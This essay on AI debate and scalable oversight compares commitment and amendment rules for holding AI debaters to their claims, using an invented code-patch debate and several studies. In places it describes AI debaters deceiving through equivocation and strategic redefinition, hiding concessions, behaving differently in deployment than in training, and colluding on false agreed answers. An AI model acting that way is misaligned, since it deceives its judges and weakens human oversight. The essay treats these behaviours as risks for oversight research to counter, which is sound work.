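Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argue that AI debate needs commitments and effect rules. They begin with a simple mathematical model in which debaters can only reveal individual true facts, such as the pixels of a picture. If the question is whether 1,000 conditions all hold, an honest debater has to reveal all 1,000 to prove it, while a dishonest one only has to avoid helping her. If the honest debater could instead claim that they all hold, her opponent would have to name one that fails.

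In Kovařík and Carey's example of a richer debate, the judge can inspect only one pixel of a picture. One debater says a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. They continue until one of them contradicts its own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check. Consistency should be easier for the debater describing the real picture, so Kovařík and Carey conclude that commitments and general claims "seem critical for the success of debate".

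They don't say which effect rules to use, and their argument covers open contradictions better than equivocation. They note that a program can stop a debater from repeating an exact sentence, but that only a judge can recognise the same point in new words. Noticing that a debater has changed the point while keeping the words is at least as hard.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) applied Prakken's effect rules to 192 live debates about British politics among 13 students and nine versions of language models. A model labelled each sentence as a claim, a concession or another kind of move, then updated the commitment stores. It also decided whether two statements meant the same thing. A debater lost by conceding its opponent's opening claim or retracting its own.

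Readers rated all nine model versions as more persuasive than any of the students. But when Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by wins under the rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. That ranking may be unreliable because each model decided for itself whether it had conceded. A model trained to win would learn never to admit conceding, so in AI debate somebody other than the debaters has to record what each side has committed to.

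### One patch under seven rules

The following comparison is an original analysis of an invented debate, and nobody has tested it. A company's program imports customer records and crashes when a field is blank. Blank fields reach the program in two forms. Some contain text of zero length, and others are missing values, with no text at all. A developer has written a patch. Alice says that it fixes the crash, and Bob says that it does not. The judge can read a few lines of code or run a test, but cannot review the whole program. Alice argues in two steps:

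1. The patch handles all empty inputs.
2. If the patch handles all empty inputs, the program will no longer crash on blank fields.

The patch handles zero-length text but still crashes on missing values. Step 1 is therefore true if "empty" means only zero-length and false if it also covers missing values, while the reverse holds for step 2. Alice's store contains the sentence "the patch handles all empty inputs", which fits both readings, so a switch between them won't show up in the store unless it also contains a definition of "empty".

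To see how each rule affects an honest mistake, suppose that in a second debate the patch works for both kinds of blank field. Alice defends it honestly but mistakenly says that the check for missing values is in the function that reads the file. It is actually in the function that saves the record. Bob looks in the reading function and reports that the check isn't there.

Under **free amendment**, the dishonest Alice can redefine "empty" whenever she likes. When Bob runs the patch on a missing value and it crashes, she says she meant zero-length text. If he then attacks step 2, she says that "empty" includes missing values after all. She can avoid losing as long as she can make the last change. The honest Alice corrects her mistake in one sentence, but the judge has to keep track of every version.

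Under a **sealed commitment**, Alice writes her definition and the location of each check in a note that nobody opens until Bob has attacked. Bob has to guess which step is false, so a dishonest Alice escapes half the time if he gets only one attack. An honest Alice gets no warning of her mistake before the judge reads it.

With a **disclosed opening statement and a strict bar**, Bob reads the note first and attacks the step that is false under Alice's definition. The evasion fails, and the judge has little to read. But the honest Alice cannot correct the location she gave, so the judge finds no check there and may reject a sound patch.

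**Amendment for good cause** keeps the published note but lets Alice change it for an accepted reason. The honest Alice can name the right function, so the judge can look there. The dishonest Alice has no comparable reason to change her definition, because a failed test shows what the patch does, not what she meant by a word. However, the judge has to assess the excuse, and a weak judge may accept a bad one if it is fluent.

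**Amendment for a fee** removes that task. If winning is worth 100 and each change costs 30, the honest Alice corrects her mistake and keeps 70. The dishonest Alice will also pay if redefining "empty" raises her chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points, which it will if the debate ends before Bob can attack the new definition.

If Bob can **question an earlier copy** of Alice, he can ask it whether "empty" includes missing values and then attack the step that the answer makes false, which usually defeats the evasion. But a copy of the honest Alice will repeat the wrong location, and her later correction will look like a lie unless the rules let her explain it. The judge reads a short question and answer instead of a full set of definitions.

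**Preclusion of settled sub-claims** can help the dishonest Alice if the judge settles a sentence without fixing its meaning. Suppose the judge first accepts step 1 on the narrow reading. If Bob may never dispute that sentence again, Alice can defend step 2 with the wide reading, and he cannot point out that step 1 is then false. If the ruling includes the narrow definition, she cannot switch to the wide one. The honest Alice can accept a ruling that the reading function contains no check, as long as she may still show the judge the check in the saving function.

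| Rule | Does redefining "empty" work? | What happens to the honest mistake? | What must the judge read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free amendment | Yes, if Alice makes the last change | She corrects it freely | Every version |
| Sealed commitment | Half the time, with one attack | It surfaces too late to correct | The opened note and one attack |
| Disclosed statement, strict bar | No | It may lose her the debate | The note and the attacked step |
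| Good cause | Only if the judge accepts a bad excuse | She corrects it | Both versions and the reason |
| Fee | Sometimes, at a price | She corrects it at a price | Both versions |
| Earlier copy | Usually not | It may look like a lie | One question and answer |
| Preclusion | Yes, unless the ruling fixes the meaning | It does little harm if the ruling is narrow | The settled points and the current dispute |

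The best rule for this debate combines several of these. Alice publishes her definitions before Bob attacks. She may change one openly, but the change applies to her whole argument, and Bob may then attack any step it affects. She may not go back to a definition she has abandoned.

The ban on returning to an abandoned reading stops the endless retraction that Krabbe saw in Hamblin's system. Alice can change her definition only once if there are two readings, but four times if there are five, so Bob may then need five attacks. If the debate has fewer turns than that, a fee or a requirement of good cause has to discourage the changes.

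Krabbe's retraction rules show which other claims a change should affect. If Alice redefines "empty", both steps are open again because both use the word. A separate argument about the patch's speed is unaffected. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents, in which a revision adds a new version of a claim and leaves the old one in place. In its example, a drone sends new information about a flooded area, and the system revises only the rescue route that depends on it. The paper reports no experiments, but the format would let a judge compare Alice's definitions without searching the transcript.

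### Who decides whether a meaning has changed?

A separate model could compare Alice's statements, as in the debates by Robinson and colleagues, but over a long debate even a model with a small error rate would eventually treat an honest clarification as a change of meaning.

A list of cases is easier to check than two paragraphs of explanation. Before Bob attacks, Alice could say whether "empty" includes zero-length text, missing values, and text of only spaces. If she says that it includes missing values and later says that it doesn't, the judge only has to compare the two answers. In the iceberg debate, she would say whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air. Patent judges likewise define only the terms that the parties dispute.

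Lists work less well for words like "fair" or "significant", since nobody can list every case and the debaters may leave out the one that matters. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. A dispute over whether Alice included missing values is much narrower than such a debate.

Alice might also answer vaguely. Asked about missing values, she could reply that the patch "covers all the standard cases". *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), which models how witnesses answer questions in court, judges a commitment by the question it answers. An answer can commit the speaker to something that helps her, hurts her or does neither, or it can commit her to nothing, as Alice's does. Whoever keeps the store should record no commitment, and Alice should not be able to rely on step 1 until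 she answers. An honest debater sometimes has to say "it depends", and the judge should accept that if she says what it depends on.

Bob can abuse this rule by asking for one definition after another. Prakken notes that under some systems a debater can avoid losing by challenging every premise. One remedy he describes lets a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue for the opposite. In AI debate, the rules could require Bob to say which step would fail on each reading. He can do that for a question about missing values, but not for a pointless one about what counts as "the program".

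Explaining the purpose of a question may make it less effective, however. In one of Prakken's examples, a witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student and whether that day was in the summer holiday. He then asks whether all students are away during the holiday. If he had explained his purpose first, she might have answered more carefully. When Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice, he can give his reasons to the judge without showing them to the copy.

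### What counts as new information?

Posner's new-information test in *Harbor* would not excuse the honest Alice, because she had the whole program from the start. AI debate therefore needs a more lenient test. Alice could correct a statement by saying exactly what was wrong, giving the right version and listing what else in her argument changes. The judge can check a corrected location by looking at the code.

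Definitions are harder to handle. Suppose the patch works on both kinds of blank field, but the honest Alice forgot about missing values and defined "empty" as zero-length text. When Bob attacks step 2, she asks to widen the definition. The dishonest Alice, whose patch is faulty, would ask for the same change at the same point. Alice's motive is hard to establish, but Bob can attack the new definition with a test on missing values, which crashes the faulty patch but not the sound one.

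If Bob can still reply and the judge can check the new claim, the judge can allow the change without asking why Alice wants it. Otherwise, her reason matters. Rules for AI debate should therefore follow US federal courts in accepting almost any openly declared correction early on and very few at the end.

### Training and deployment

During training, a commitment rule works mainly through its effect on later debates. Suppose dishonest redefinition earns a debater 10 points, and developers can examine one debate in ten. If they catch every redefinition in the debates they examine, a penalty above 90 points makes dishonest redefinition lose points on average. The judge may still get many debates wrong while the debater learns. After deployment, nobody updates the model in response to the result, so the penalty would do nothing about the nine in ten redefinitions that the same audit would miss.

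In deployment, getting the right answer should therefore take priority. If Alice makes a late correction that the judge can verify, the judge should use it, or reopen the debate so that Bob can reply. During training, developers might exclude the same correction to teach debaters to check their work earlier. But the training and deployment rules cannot differ too much. A model that has learned to defend its mistakes under strict training rules may keep defending them in deployment, even when the rules allow corrections. If a model can tell training from deployment and expects lenient rules in deployment, it may also behave differently there.

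Little current evidence shows how debaters would adapt to such rules. Elasky and colleagues, for example, set out to test only a "narrower prerequisite" for training, namely whether debate helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

Binding a model to its claims in every later debate would usually be a mistake. In training, the same model often argues both sides of a question, so it would contradict itself by design. Its definitions may also differ from one debate to the next for good reason, since one program may treat missing values as empty and another may not. And if a judge had accepted a false claim, the error would carry over into every later debate.

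A narrower rule could apply to debates about the same program. The judge's definition of "empty" would carry over unless a debater openly asked to change it. The judge could consider earlier findings about the patch as evidence, and either side could challenge them. Developers could also search old transcripts for a model that repeatedly defines a word in whichever way helps its case, since that pattern would be better evidence about the model than a single contradiction.

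### One adviser and no opponent

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer, and the judge may question it. Researchers usually use consultancy as a comparison for debate and assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. The judge can require definitions, keep a store and question earlier copies, as in a debate. But no opponent tells the judge which definition matters, so a judge who has never heard of missing values will not ask Alice whether "empty" includes them.

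Consultancy, in which a judge hears a single adviser, has had mostly poor results. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues found that it made judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. None of these studies tested strict commitment rules, but such rules would not stop an adviser from leaving out the fact that matters.

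*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) deals with this by changing what counts as evidence. It adapts interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who chooses what to check. In this version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review. Only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence, so the model's explanations don't count, however good they are.

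In their main example, a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the discussion starts, the organizer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. The model cannot influence the list or the draw. If one requirement in 40 fails, each draw has a 1 in 40 chance of finding a failure, regardless of the model's output. She can also follow up anything suspicious, as long as she keeps drawing some requirements at random.

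More checks catch more false claims, but each one gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, because the person may make a mistake or the model may answer badly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix multiplication, using assumed rates for these errors. Five quick random checks accept a false result at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. For one complete recalculation, which takes the same total effort, the corresponding figures are 6.2% and 93.8%. If ten quick checks were each as reliable as those five, they would accept a false result only about 0.1% of the time, but they might accept a true one only 83% of the time.

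If the model revises its claim, the review starts again and the evidence gathered for the old claim no longer counts. This works like an amendment fee that rises as the review goes on, except that nobody has to set its level. But restarting also gives a dishonest model more chances to get a false claim accepted. If each review accepts a false claim 5% of the time, a model that makes ten false claims has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. The person could allow a 2.5% error rate in the first review and halve it for each later one. The total risk would then stay below 5%, though each new review would need more checks.

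The guarantee holds only if someone knows how likely each check is to expose a false claim. That is possible for a schedule with a complete list of requirements, but much harder for a claim that a policy is "effective". The person also has to decide what the claim means before the review starts, because random checks of the wrong requirements would be useless. The published simulations used a second language model in place of the person. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

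### The case for mediation

All these rules are meant to control changes of position. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) encourages them instead. In its method, which borrows from human mediation, two models that disagree look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then judges the result.

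Mediation suits honest misunderstandings. If Alice and Bob are both honest but mean different things by "empty", a strict debate may hold each to a definition the other never accepted. A mediator would ask what they expect to happen with a missing value. One test would show what does happen, and they could then agree about the patch.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, chosen so that exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. Judges averaged 62.1% after mediation and 49.2% after a debate in which the advisers had to keep their original answers. Picking an adviser at random would have given 50%. On these questions, judges also did worse after the debate than when they read the advisers' separate arguments, with no discussion between them, and averaged 57%.

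However, the judge contributed very little to the mediated result. The advisers agreed on nearly every question, and in the main results one judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always following the more accurate adviser in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, slightly better than mediation, though a judge might not know in advance which one that was. Mediation's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges. With one pair of advisers, stronger judges did about three percentage points better after a debate than after mediation.

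The freedom to change answers was not always useful. The published counts show how often each adviser changed its answer while the two disagreed. GPT-4o switched about 86% of the time when it was right and about 87% when it was wrong, so a switch was almost no evidence that its earlier answer was wrong. Kimi K2 switched 27% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so its switches were much more informative. Developers should measure this difference before they decide how freely a model may change its answer.

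A more serious limit is that Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are trying to help. They warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer. They did not use the method in training, and if developers rewarded agreement there, models might learn to agree whether or not they had found the right answer. A dishonest Alice could also propose the wrong crux. If she persuaded Bob that the patch's safety depended only on zero-length text, the patch would pass the test and they would agree it was safe.

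Krabbe's idea of holding strict debates inside a lenient one could combine the two methods. The advisers could change their answers freely while they looked for the crux. Once they found it, they would write down its meaning and debate it under strict rules. They could still give up their original answers afterwards, but would have to keep the meaning they had agreed on. The judge should also send a random sample of agreed answers to a new opponent, since otherwise two advisers who agree on a false answer would face no challenge.
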